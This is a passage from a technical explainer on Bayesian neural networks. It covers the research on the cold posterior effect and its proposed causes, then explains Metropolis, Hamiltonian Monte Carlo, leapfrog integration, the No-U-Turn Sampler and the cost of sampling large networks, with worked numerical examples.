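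p_T(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w).

With T = 0.1, the likelihood counts every training example ten times. Full tempering does this too, but it also turns a Gaussian prior with variance τ² into one with variance Tτ². It is therefore equivalent to tempering the likelihood and using a narrower prior. In the one-weight example from before, the two versions give these posterior probabilities:

| w | T = 1 | T = 0.5, likelihood and prior | T = 0.5, likelihood only |
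|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.271 | 0.168 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.589 | 0.796 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Full tempering and likelihood-only tempering both make w = 1 more probable. Full tempering makes w = 2 less probable because it also squares the prior, which disfavours large weights. The average output at x = 1, where the observed target was 0.8, rises from 0.58 to 0.64 with full tempering and to 0.72 with likelihood-only tempering.

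### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that cold posteriors predicted better than the exact posterior and named this the cold posterior effect. They used a mini-batch sampler on two problems. When they averaged 27 ResNet-20 networks (20-layer image networks) on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log predictive density both improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average predicted better than at T = 1, where it did worse than a single conventionally trained network. When they averaged 7 CNN-LSTM networks on IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

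Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had sampled at temperatures below 1, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at T = 1.

If the exact posterior predicts badly, the sampler, the prior or the likelihood must be at fault. To test the sampler, Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network from its prior and used it to generate 100 training examples, so the prior and likelihood were known to be correct. Both HMC and the mini-batch sampler then predicted best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, the poor predictions at T = 1 persisted for batch sizes from 32 to 256. These checks make a gross sampling error less likely, but the comparison with HMC covered only networks with ten units per layer.

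When they tested the prior, however, they found that a typical ResNet-20 drawn from the standard Gaussian prior gave high probability to the same few classes whatever the photograph. This effect persisted when they changed the prior's variance, and it was stronger in larger networks. They concluded that the prior was probably part of the cause.

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with HMC. They ran the IMDB network at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10 and averaged 40 networks at each. Accuracy and log predictive density were best at T = 1, and only the calibration error improved slightly at lower temperatures. They also ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with its default settings and got an accuracy of 0.855 at T = 1, well above the 0.81 in the original paper. The effect on IMDB therefore seems to have come from how the sampler ran, not from the posterior itself.

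They could reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10. They used the mini-batch sampler of Wenzel and colleagues and switched off data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the photographs). They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, with filter response normalisation, which treats each photograph separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
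|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling raised the accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it without augmentation, whichever type of normalisation was used. The log predictive density changed in the same direction as the accuracy in all four rows. Augmentation improved accuracy very little at T = 1, by about half a point with batch normalisation, but by almost six points at T = 0.1.

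Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1 per cent at T = 1, and the log predictive density was practically the same at both temperatures. They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and thought the effect remained, whereas Izmailov and colleagues interpreted the same numbers as near-optimal performance at T = 1. At most a small part of the original effect remained in this test.

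### Why augmentation and batch normalisation break the likelihood

Data augmentation does not fit a likelihood that has one factor for each independent example. Wenzel and colleagues flipped photographs left to right and shifted them by a few pixels, keeping the label. Altered copies of the same photograph share one label, so they are not new observations. Each pass through the data also uses a different random copy, so the sampler has no fixed likelihood.

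Kapoor and colleagues worked out which distribution a mini-batch sampler aims at in this case. If it picks at random among K alterations t₁ to t_K, the gradient for example i is on average that of

(1/K) Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w).

The factor for this example is therefore Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the label on the K copies. These means generally do not add up to one over the classes, so they are not a probability distribution for the label. For example, if a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one of two copies and 0.5 and 0.5 on the other, the geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to 0.89.

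An ordinary mean of the probabilities would be a proper likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues show that we can rewrite the sampler's target with this likelihood if we move the ratio of the two means into the prior. But the prior then depends on the training data, so it no longer describes what we believed before seeing the data.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over the current mini-batch, so the output for one photograph depends on which other photographs are in the batch. As a result, p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) has no single value and the likelihood does not split into one factor per example. Filter response normalisation avoids this because the output for each photograph depends only on that photograph.

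### Augmented copies as correlated data

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain why a different temperature can compensate for augmentation. Their simplest example is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ² from n measurements. We make B copies of each measurement and add independent noise with variance σ_η² to every copy. Copies of the same measurement are correlated because they share its deviation from the mean. If we ignore this and treat all Bn numbers as independent, the posterior is too narrow. Tempering the likelihood restores exactly the right posterior if

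T* = (σ_η² + Bσ²) / (σ_η² + σ²).

With σ = σ_η = 1 and ten copies, T* is 5.5, so the posterior is hot. Wenzel and colleagues needed a cold posterior, but the results differ only because the two groups count the data differently. Bachmann and colleagues count all Bn copies. The usual mini-batch sampler scales its gradient as if there were only n examples, which divides the log likelihood by B. With that scaling, the right temperature is T*/B = 0.55, which is cold. In general, it lies between 1/B, if the copies are as informative as independent examples, and 1, if they only repeat one another.

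Augmentation adds no information in this example, since the ten noisy copies together contain slightly less information about the mean than the original measurement did. The temperature only corrects for how we entered them. Augmenting photographs can add information, because a network can learn from a flipped copy that a cat facing left is still a cat.

If flipping an image doesn't change a network's output, training on flipped copies adds no information. Bachmann and colleagues therefore predicted that networks less sensitive to the alterations would need less cooling, and they tested this with networks designed to respond little to flips and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation greatly lowered the best temperature for an ordinary ResNet-20 but hardly changed it for the less sensitive network. For a network that was almost completely insensitive to its alterations, the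 ordinary posterior on n examples was about as good as any tempered one. Adding a random rotation of 10 degrees, to which this network was sensitive, made cooling necessary again.

They also found the same best temperature whether they tempered the whole posterior or only the likelihood. This suggests that the prior was not the main problem in these tests.

However, a proper likelihood for augmented data does not necessarily remove the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues built one in 2021 by averaging the network's outputs over the altered copies of each photograph, and still found that cold posteriors predicted better, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Bachmann and colleagues object that this model treats the copies as hidden causes of the original photograph, although the copies are made from it.

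### A likelihood that expects too much label noise

Kapoor and colleagues trace the effect to what the softmax likelihood implies about wrong labels. Imagine that the network could assign any class probabilities to a training image, and that all assignments were equally probable beforehand. After we observe one label, the expected probability of the observed class is 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes this is only 2 per cent. If we temper the likelihood, each label counts as 1/T observations and the expected probability becomes

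(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T).

At T = 0.01 this is 101/200, or 50.5 per cent. The labels in CIFAR-10 and similar data sets are nearly all correct, so Kapoor and colleagues argue that a cold posterior represents our beliefs about them better than the exact one. Augmentation makes the problem worse, because if the network's predictions on K altered copies are unrelated, the original image counts as only 1/K of an observation.

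The 2 per cent figure illustrates the problem but does not predict how a network will behave. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian prior over weights does not make all class probabilities equally likely, and the networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled at T = 1 were often very confident.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from this argument and needs no tempering. They add a factor to the prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, whichever class is predicted. The factor is a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities with parameter α. The expected probability of the observed class is then (α + 1)/(Cα + 1), which is again 50.5 per cent for α = 0.01 and C = 100 classes. In tests with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ordinary softmax likelihood worked best at T = 0.001, while the modified model, which they ran in a Gaussian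 approximation, did about equally well at all temperatures, including T = 1. This is good evidence that the assumed label noise matters, although the new prior depends on the training images and has a parameter to choose.

Tempering may be a legitimate choice of likelihood. In regression it clearly is, because raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian, up to a constant, with noise variance Tσ². In classification the tempered probabilities no longer add up to one. For example, at T = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum would change the posterior, because the sum depends on the weights. We could assign the missing 0.42 to an extra class that never occurs, but Wenzel and colleagues reject this as un-Bayesian because we know that the class is impossible. Kapoor and colleagues find the extra class acceptable, but prefer to think of each label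 as 1/T observations.

The way people collect labels may also justify some cooling. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Aitchison argued in 2020 that curators often keep only images on which several labellers agree. If three labellers each choose the class independently with probability p, they all choose it with probability p³, which is the likelihood at T = 1/3.

### The prior and the approximation as causes

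The evidence that the prior causes the effect varies with the type of network. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) reports that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian reduced the effect in fully connected networks. In ResNets, priors that correlate neighbouring weights of an image filter improved classification but slightly increased the effect. A better prior should have reduced the effect if a bad prior were the whole explanation. Kapoor and colleagues add that the effect in the fully connected networks was small to begin with, about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on pictures of clothing.

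A stronger case comes from reinforcement learning, where van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found the effect without augmentation. Their networks learned to play simplified arcade games by estimating the future reward of each action. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game used to tune the settings at T = 1. Scores at T = 1 improved when the Gaussian prior was replaced with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks improved them further and almost closed the gap to the MAP networks in three games.

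The likelihood was wrong here too, since the usual assumption that the reward estimates have Gaussian errors failed a statistical test in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues used error distributions learned from trained players, T = 1 beat the MAP networks in all but one game, where the networks learned nothing. But all the scores were well below those with only a learned prior, probably because the sharply peaked likelihoods made training difficult. So a more realistic likelihood removed the cold posterior effect without improving the predictions.

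The most recent evidence comes from methods that approximate the posterior without MCMC. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven such methods on three image data sets. They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, used no data augmentation and ran each configuration with three random seeds. For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves of the four priors largely overlapped.

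The method mattered much more. Cooling helped most with two methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight. It had mixed effects with a Gaussian fitted around the MAP network, and little effect with methods that train a group of networks and push their weights apart. Cheng and colleagues cite other 2026 work that found that independent Gaussians can exaggerate the variance of the predictions, and that cooling compensates for this. Approximation error can therefore produce a cold posterior effect on its own. Because the study included no MCMC sampler and kept the scale of each prior fixed, it does not show how the exact posterior responds to the prior.

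For image classifiers sampled by MCMC, data augmentation remains the best-supported explanation, because turning it off reversed the result. The label-noise argument describes part of the same mechanism. A poor prior can contribute, as it did in the arcade games, but the evidence does not support it as a general cause. Inaccurate sampling probably explains the original IMDB result, though not the CIFAR-10 one.

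There may be no single cause. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that tempering can partly correct many kinds of wrong assumption. They added that no realistic model is exactly right, so we should not expect T = 1 to be best every time. If so, T is another setting to tune on held-out data, and the Bayesian approach loses some of the advantage Neal saw in not needing a validation set.

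## Drawing networks from the posterior: from Metropolis to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Once we have chosen the likelihood, the prior and the temperature, the posterior average is defined for every input, but we still have to compute it. We can't use a table like the one for a single weight, because with ten grid points for each weight, a network with only 100 weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows. A computer that evaluated 10¹⁸ networks per second would take 10⁸² seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

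Almost all of those rows would have a negligible posterior probability, so we might try random sampling instead of a grid. Drawing networks from the prior is easy. If we draw w₁, w₂ and so on from it and write Lₛ for the likelihood of wₛ, then

p(y′ | x′, D) ≈ Σₛ Lₛ p(y′ | x′, wₛ) / Σₛ Lₛ.

This works well for one weight. Some draws count for less than others, so the sample is only as precise as a smaller number of equally weighted draws. A standard approximation for that number is (Σₛ Lₛ)² / Σₛ Lₛ². In the example, 100 draws from the prior give about the same precision as 55 draws from the posterior.

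Suppose that a model has 100 such weights, each with its own observation. Because the likelihoods multiply, the share of useful draws falls to 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, so we would need about 10²⁶ draws from the prior to match one draw from the posterior. The weights of a real network are not independent in this way, but the problem is the same. A network with random weights classifies photographs about as well as guessing does, and we would practically never draw one that fits thousands of labels.

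### Replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution

One option is to replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample. MacKay's Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian around a peak of the posterior. Variational inference adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the posterior. The usual choice is a "mean-field" distribution, which treats the weights as independent. Both methods turn the integral into an optimisation problem, which takes far less computing than a long simulation.

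These approximations have an error that more computing cannot remove, because the posterior generally does not have the assumed shape. If w can be any number in the one-weight example, the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.53. It gives weights above 2 a probability of 0.5 per cent, but the true probability is about 5 per cent, because large positive weights fit the observation nearly as well as moderate ones. A mean-field approximation also ignores all correlations between weights, as Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*.

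Izmailov and colleagues measured part of this loss on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Their mean-field approximation chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 88.8 per cent of the test photographs, while one HMC chain matched the average of two others on 94.0 per cent. They also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three networks from one chain. The networks lay on three seemingly separate peaks, and a single Gaussian would cover only one of them well.

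### The Metropolis algorithm

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself. Metropolis and colleagues published the original algorithm in 1953 to simulate molecules, and physicists had used it for forty years when Neal (1993), in *Probabilistic Inference Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, recommended such methods for problems in artificial intelligence. The algorithm repeats three steps from the current weights w:

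1. Propose new weights w′ by adding a small random change to w. The reverse change must be equally probable.
2. Compute the ratio a = p(D | w′) p(w′) / (p(D | w) p(w)).
3. Move to w′ with probability min(1, a). Otherwise stay at w and count it again.

This is the ratio of the two posterior densities, because the normalising constant p(D) cancels. Programs compute the logarithm of a, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store.

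To run the algorithm on the five-point grid, we propose a move of one place left or right, each with probability 1/2, and reject any move off the grid. The product of likelihood and prior in the first table was 0.278 for w = 0, 0.605 for w = 1 and 0.128 for w = 2.

- From 1 to 2, the ratio is 0.128/0.605, so the acceptance probability is 0.21.
- From 1 to 0, the ratio is 0.278/0.605, so the acceptance probability is 0.46.
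- From 0 to 1, the ratio is 2.2, so the chain always accepts.

A chain at w = 1 therefore stays there with probability 1 − 0.21/2 − 0.46/2 ≈ 0.66. These repeats are necessary because they give a probable network a larger share of the average.

Suppose we start the chain at w = 3, the second least probable point. We can compute exactly where it will be after any number of steps:

| Steps | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
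|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.173 | 0.534 | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.262 | 0.586 | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| Posterior | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.589 | 0.125 | 0.010 |

After 20 steps, every probability is within 0.001 of its posterior value. The first few steps still depend on the starting point, so we discard them as burn-in.

### Why the chain settles on the posterior

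If 1,000 chains are already distributed according to the posterior, 589 are at w = 1 and 125 are at w = 2. Half of the chains at w = 1 propose a move to 2, and 21 per cent of these proposals are accepted, so about 62 chains move right. Half of the chains at w = 2 propose a move to 1, and all of these proposals are accepted, so about 62 chains move left, cancelling the flow to the right.

They cancel for every pair of points. Write π(w) for the posterior density and q for the probability of proposing w′ from w, which equals that of proposing w from w′. The flow from w to w′ is then

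π(w) q min(1, π(w′)/π(w)) = q min(π(w), π(w′)),

and swapping w and w′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. This property is called detailed balance. Since every point loses as much probability to each other point as it gains from it, a chain that has reached the posterior distribution keeps it. If the chain can also get from any region to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, it approaches the posterior from any starting point.

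### Why random walks are slow

We cannot tell from detailed balance how long the chain takes to approach the posterior. In his 2022 talk, Neal called the simple Metropolis algorithm "hopelessly slow" for anything beyond toy networks.

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, illustrates the problem using a two-variable Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Its density forms a narrow ridge with a standard deviation of 1.41 along it and 0.14 across it. Most proposed steps much larger than 0.14 land off the ridge, and the chain rejects them. The chain therefore takes steps of about 0.14, but it must travel about ten times that far to reach a new part of the ridge.

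The steps go in random directions and mostly cancel. The variance of the distance covered grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the typical distance grows only with the square root of that number. Covering ten step lengths therefore takes about 100 accepted steps, instead of the ten that would be enough if they all went the same way. The posteriors of neural networks have ridges too, since some combinations of weights change the output a lot and others hardly at all.

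Neal found that in this example, proposals with a standard deviation of 2.0 are about as efficient as HMC, even though the chain accepts only 6 per cent of them, because a single accepted proposal crosses the whole ridge. But such large proposals work only when the distribution is narrow in a single direction. With many narrow directions, a large random step almost certainly goes too far in at least one of them.

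More dimensions slow down the random walk even without a ridge. Suppose there are d weights, all independent and similarly distributed, and each proposal changes every weight by about ς. On average, each weight adds an amount proportional to ς² to the drop in log density, so the total drop is proportional to dς². This total must stay near 1 or the chain will reject almost every proposal, so ς has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The number of steps needed to reach a nearly independent point is proportional to 1/ς², and therefore to d. Each step also takes computing time proportional to d, so the total computing time is proportional to d².

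### Momentum and energy

A chain could move much faster if it kept going in one direction for many steps. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth found a way to do this in 1987, for simulations in particle physics. Applied to a neural network, their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the list of weights as the position of an object that slides without friction over a landscape. Its height is the potential energy

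U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w).

Apart from a constant, U(w) is the loss with weight decay that ordinary training minimises. Good networks have low U, and backpropagation computes the gradient ∇U(w), the list of derivatives of U with respect to each weight.

The object also has a momentum r, an extra list of d numbers with no meaning for the network. We draw each of them from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total energy is

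H(w, r) = U(w) + |r|²/2,

and we sample w and r together from a density proportional to exp(−H). This density is the product of p(D | w) p(w) and a Gaussian density for r. The weights and the momentum are therefore independent, and if we draw pairs and ignore r, the weights follow the posterior.

The object moves according to two equations:

dw/dt = r and dr/dt = −∇U(w).

The momentum carries the weights along, and the slope changes the momentum. Going uphill slows the object down and going downhill speeds it up, but the total energy stays the same, because

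dH/dt = ∇U(w)·dw/dt + r·dr/dt = ∇U(w)·r − r·∇U(w) = 0.

So if we could follow the motion exactly, even a very long path would end at the same joint density it started with, and a Metropolis test on w and r together would always accept the endpoint.

### Leapfrog steps and the acceptance test

A computer has to follow the path in small steps of some size ε. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, updates w and r at the same time from their old values, and even for a one-dimensional Gaussian its path spirals off to infinity. HMC normally uses the leapfrog method, which staggers the updates:

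r ← r − (ε/2) ∇U(w),
w ← w + ε r,
r ← r − (ε/2) ∇U(w).

The first line of each leapfrog step reuses the gradient from the third line of the previous step, so each step needs only one new gradient. Neal notes that the steps resemble gradient descent with momentum, a standard training method. But training has friction, which lets the weights come to rest in a valley, while HMC conserves energy, so the weights keep moving.

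Here are two leapfrog steps in the one-weight example, with w free to take any value. We start at w = 1 with a momentum of −1 and use ε = 0.4:

| Leapfrog steps | w | r | U(w) | r²/2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 1.003 |
| 1 | 0.525 | −1.097 | 0.341 | 0.601 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 0.123 | −0.496 | 0.927 | 0.123 | 1.050 |

The weight first slides down towards the minimum at 0.64, picking up speed, and then climbs the other side. H would have stayed at 1.003 with exact motion, but it has risen by 0.047, so the chain accepts the end point with probability exp(−0.047) = 0.95. A simple Metropolis proposal from w = 1 to the same point would be accepted with probability exp(0.503 − 0.927) = 0.65. The probability is higher in HMC because a fall in kinetic energy offsets most of the rise in potential energy.

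The test is valid because the leapfrog method has two properties. If we reverse the momentum at the end of a path and take the same number of steps, we return exactly to the start. And a small region of starting points maps to a region of the same volume, because each line of the update shifts one variable by an amount that depends only on the other. Consider a small region A of volume V and the region B to which it maps. The probability flow from A to B is proportional to

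V exp(−H_A) min(1, exp(H_A − H_B)) = V min(exp(−H_A), exp(−H_B)),

which is the same in both directions, as before. For a scheme that stretched or squeezed volumes, we would have to correct the test with the determinant of a huge matrix of derivatives.

The complete algorithm is short:

```
given: weights w, step size ε, number of leapfrog steps L

for each draw:
    r  ← d independent Gaussian(0, 1) numbers
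    w′ ← w;  r′ ← r
    repeat L times:
        r′ ← r′ − (ε/2) ∇U(w′)
        w′ ← w′ + ε r′
        r′ ← r′ − (ε/2) ∇U(w′)
    with probability min(1, exp(H(w, r) − H(w′, r′))):
        w ← w′
    store w
```

Drawing a fresh momentum each time is essential. Without it, the total energy H would stay almost constant, and the chain could never reach a point where U exceeds the initial value of H.

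### Step size and trajectory length

If ε is too large, the simulated path diverges. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, each leapfrog step multiplies (w, r) by a matrix with determinant 1 and trace 2 − ε²/σ². Repeated multiplication keeps the path bounded only if the trace lies between −2 and 2, which requires ε < 2σ. With many weights, the narrowest direction of the posterior sets the limit. When ε is below this limit, the error in H typically oscillates rather than growing with the length of the path. In Neal's 2022 talk, the error stayed within about 0.3 over 100 steps for an image classifier with 239,370 weights.

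The limit can also vary from one region of weight space to another. A chain with a fixed step size ε that suits most of the posterior may almost never enter a region that needs smaller steps, even if that region has a lot of probability, and nothing in the run will look wrong. Neal suggests choosing ε at random before each path, so that some paths have small enough steps.

The trajectory length εL determines how far the chain travels between draws. If it is too short, HMC becomes a random walk again, and if it is too long, the path turns round and wastes computation. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, we can solve the equations of motion exactly:

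w(t) = w(0) cos(t/σ) + σ r(0) sin(t/σ).

At t = πσ/2, the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so the new weight is σ r(0), which is an independent draw because it does not depend on the old weight. At t = 2πσ, the weight is back where it started, so a chain with this trajectory length would never move.

When a network has many weights, no single path length is ideal for all of them. Neal ran HMC on 100 independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. He used 150 leapfrog steps of about 0.013, for a total length of 1.95. When he kept the step size fixed, variables with standard deviations near 0.31 completed almost a full cycle on each path and ended close to where they started. Varying the step size at random by up to 20 per cent solved the problem.

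Neal gave simple Metropolis the same computing time as HMC on these variables by counting 150 Metropolis steps as one iteration. After 1,000 iterations, the HMC estimates of most of the means had errors about a tenth as large as those from Metropolis. Because the error of such estimates falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the run's length, the random walk would have needed a run about 100 times as long to match HMC's accuracy.

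HMC also scales better with the number of weights. Under the earlier assumption of independent, similar weights, the error in H over a path of fixed length is proportional to dε⁴. Keeping it near 1 requires ε to shrink only in proportion to d^(−1/4), so the number of leapfrog steps grows as d^(1/4) and the total computation as d^(5/4). Going from 100 weights to a million multiplies the computation by 100,000, compared with 100 million for the random walk. The same analysis gives the most efficient acceptance rates, about 65 per cent for HMC and 23 per cent for the random walk. Neal admits that no practical problem satisfies the assumption, so these figures are only a guide.

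HMC can also be slow to explore the scales of a prior when they are inferred, as in automatic relevance determination. Suppose the variance of 1,000 weights can plausibly change by a factor of four. The log of their prior density then varies over a range of 693, while one HMC draw typically changes it by only about 11. Neal estimates that the chain needs about 320 draws to reach an independent value of the scale. He uses HMC only for the weights and, between paths, draws each scale from its exact distribution given the weights, which is the gamma distribution from the previous section. Drawing one group of variables from its exact distribution given the rest is called Gibbs sampling. It may be no faster here than updating the scales with HMC, but it is simpler and lets him base each weight's step size on the current scales.

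### The No-U-Turn Sampler

Choosing L used to take several trial runs and some expertise. Hoffman and Gelman (2011) automated the choice in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*. Their method, NUTS, extends each path until it starts to turn back.

A path that began at w and has reached w′ with momentum r′ is still moving away from its start if (w′ − w)·r′ is positive, because this product is the rate at which half the squared distance from w grows. If we stopped the path as soon as the product became negative, the moves would no longer be reversible, because a path run backwards from the end point might stop somewhere else. The chain could then converge to the wrong distribution.

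NUTS avoids this by extending the path in both directions. It takes one leapfrog step, then two, then four, and so on, choosing at random before each doubling whether to go forwards or backwards in time. After j doublings, the path contains 2ʲ points. The doubling stops when the two ends of the path, or of any block used to build it, begin to approach each other. NUTS then picks the next weights at random from the points on the path, leaving out those from which the same procedure could not have produced the same path. It also leaves out points whose joint density is below a random threshold set at the start, which replaces the usual acceptance test.

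Hoffman and Gelman also automated the step size. During burn-in, their program lowers ε when the acceptance rate is below a target and raises it when the rate is above, making smaller and smaller adjustments. It then fixes ε for the rest of the run, because continued tuning could distort the sampled distribution. In their tests, NUTS was at least as efficient as carefully tuned HMC, even without counting the computation used for the tuning runs. *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025) still presents NUTS with automatic step-size tuning as the way to avoid tuning by hand. According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), samplers of this kind are the default in most probabilistic programming libraries (software packages for Bayesian inference).

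### What the 2021 run cost

Izmailov and colleagues used a fixed trajectory length instead of NUTS. They set the length to πσ/2, the rule for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and used the prior's standard deviation for σ. Although the chain samples from the posterior, the prior's value is a reasonable substitute because the data hardly constrain many of the weights in a large network. When the team checked the draws, most weights had about the same spread as under the prior.

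For CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5, so σ was 0.447 and the trajectory length was 0.70. With a step size of 0.00001, each trajectory took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needed the gradient on the full training set. Recent studies of HMC for neural networks had generally used no more than 100 steps. In the 2021 tests, longer trajectories improved both accuracy and log predictive density.

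The small step size also required a lot of computation. In a test on CIFAR-10, the average acceptance probability was 72 per cent with steps of 0.00001, 46 per cent with 0.00005, 22 per cent with 0.0001 and 12.5 per cent with 0.0005. Steps of 0.0001 could be more efficient than steps of 0.00001, since they need a tenth of the gradients and the acceptance rate is still almost a third as high. But these rates may not apply to a correct run, because the chains in this test moved to every end point regardless of the acceptance probability, and with large steps such chains drift away from the posterior. The predictions also got worse as the steps grew, and the log predictive density fell from −0.331 at the smallest step size to −0.895 at the largest.

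The settings for the main runs on photographs and film reviews were as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Trajectory length | 0.702 | 0.248 |
| Step size | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Gradients per draw | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Chains | 3 | 3 |
| Draws per chain (burn-in + kept) | 50 + 240 | 50 + 400 |
| Passes over the data, all chains | 61 million | 34 million |
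| Time per draw | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

The CIFAR-10 total is 3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million passes over the training data. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 passes, so the computation for the 720 kept networks was enough for about 122,000 ordinary training runs. The team used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 photographs so that each chip processed exactly 80. At an hour per draw, one chain took about 12 days.

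Many image networks use rectified linear units, whose output has a kink at zero. Izmailov and colleagues replaced them with a smooth function because this raised HMC's acceptance rate without making the predictions worse.

They wanted HMC as an accurate reference for judging faster samplers, which estimate the gradient from part of the data. They never proposed HMC as a practical way to train networks of this size. It is much more practical for smaller problems. In his 2022 talk, Neal reported sampling a network with 17,457 weights on the molecule data. With 2,500 leapfrog steps per draw, the run produced 4,000 draws in 10 hours on one graphics processor. His CIFAR-10 network needed 11 days for 500 draws on the same type of processor, with only 200 passes over the data per draw. The first 300 of those draws came from an inexact version of HMC.

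### In what sense the average becomes tractable

MCMC approximates the integral by averaging over draws. To generate them, we only need to compute the likelihood times the prior, up to a constant factor, and the gradient of that product. For independent draws, the error of the mean depends on the number of draws and how much the predictions vary, but not directly on the number of weights, d. This is why a few hundred networks can replace a table with too many rows to compute. The number of weights still affects how much computation each draw takes.

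The guarantee holds only in the limit of long runs, and nobody can say in advance how long is enough. HMC makes long moves, but it is still a local sampler. It explores a connected region of low energy well but, as *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* explains, rarely crosses a high barrier into another one. Neal considers it no better or worse at this than other local methods. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that even their run with 61 million passes could have missed a region with most of the posterior probability. Checks for convergence make this less likely but can't rule it out.

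Some barriers do not matter for prediction, because the networks on both sides compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units in a layer of 16 tanh units and flipping their signs gives 16! × 2¹⁶, or about 10¹⁸, equivalent versions of every setting of the weights. A chain that visits only one of these versions gives the same predictions as a chain that visits them all. Papamarkou and colleagues could not get their chains to converge in weight space for some networks with fewer than 100 weights, but the averages over those chains still classified new data accurately.

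## Sampling larger networks with mini-batches and trained starting points

The 2021 HMC run took 61 million passes over the training data, far more than most users could afford. The faster samplers in this section give up some of its exactness. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, divide the error of a sampled posterior average into three parts:

- Initialisation error remains when a chain still depends on its starting point after burn-in.
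- Discretisation error comes from the finite step size, which makes a chain without an acceptance test settle on a slightly different distribution from the posterior.
- Monte Carlo error comes from averaging a finite number of draws.

A longer run reduces the first and third errors but not the second, which is the discretisation error. Smaller steps reduce the discretisation error, but they also slow the chain, which makes the other two larger for the same amount of computing.

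### The price of the acceptance test

HMC's acceptance test removes the discretisation error completely. To see what this costs, take a posterior with d independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ, and HMC paths of a quarter of a cycle with leapfrog steps of ε = 0.2σ. If we skip the test, each weight's variance comes out too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ε²/4σ²) = 1.01, however many weights there are. If we apply the test, the energy errors of all the weights add up. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.01√d, and the acceptance rate collapses:

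| Weights d | Error in each variance without the test | Acceptance rate with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.00006% |

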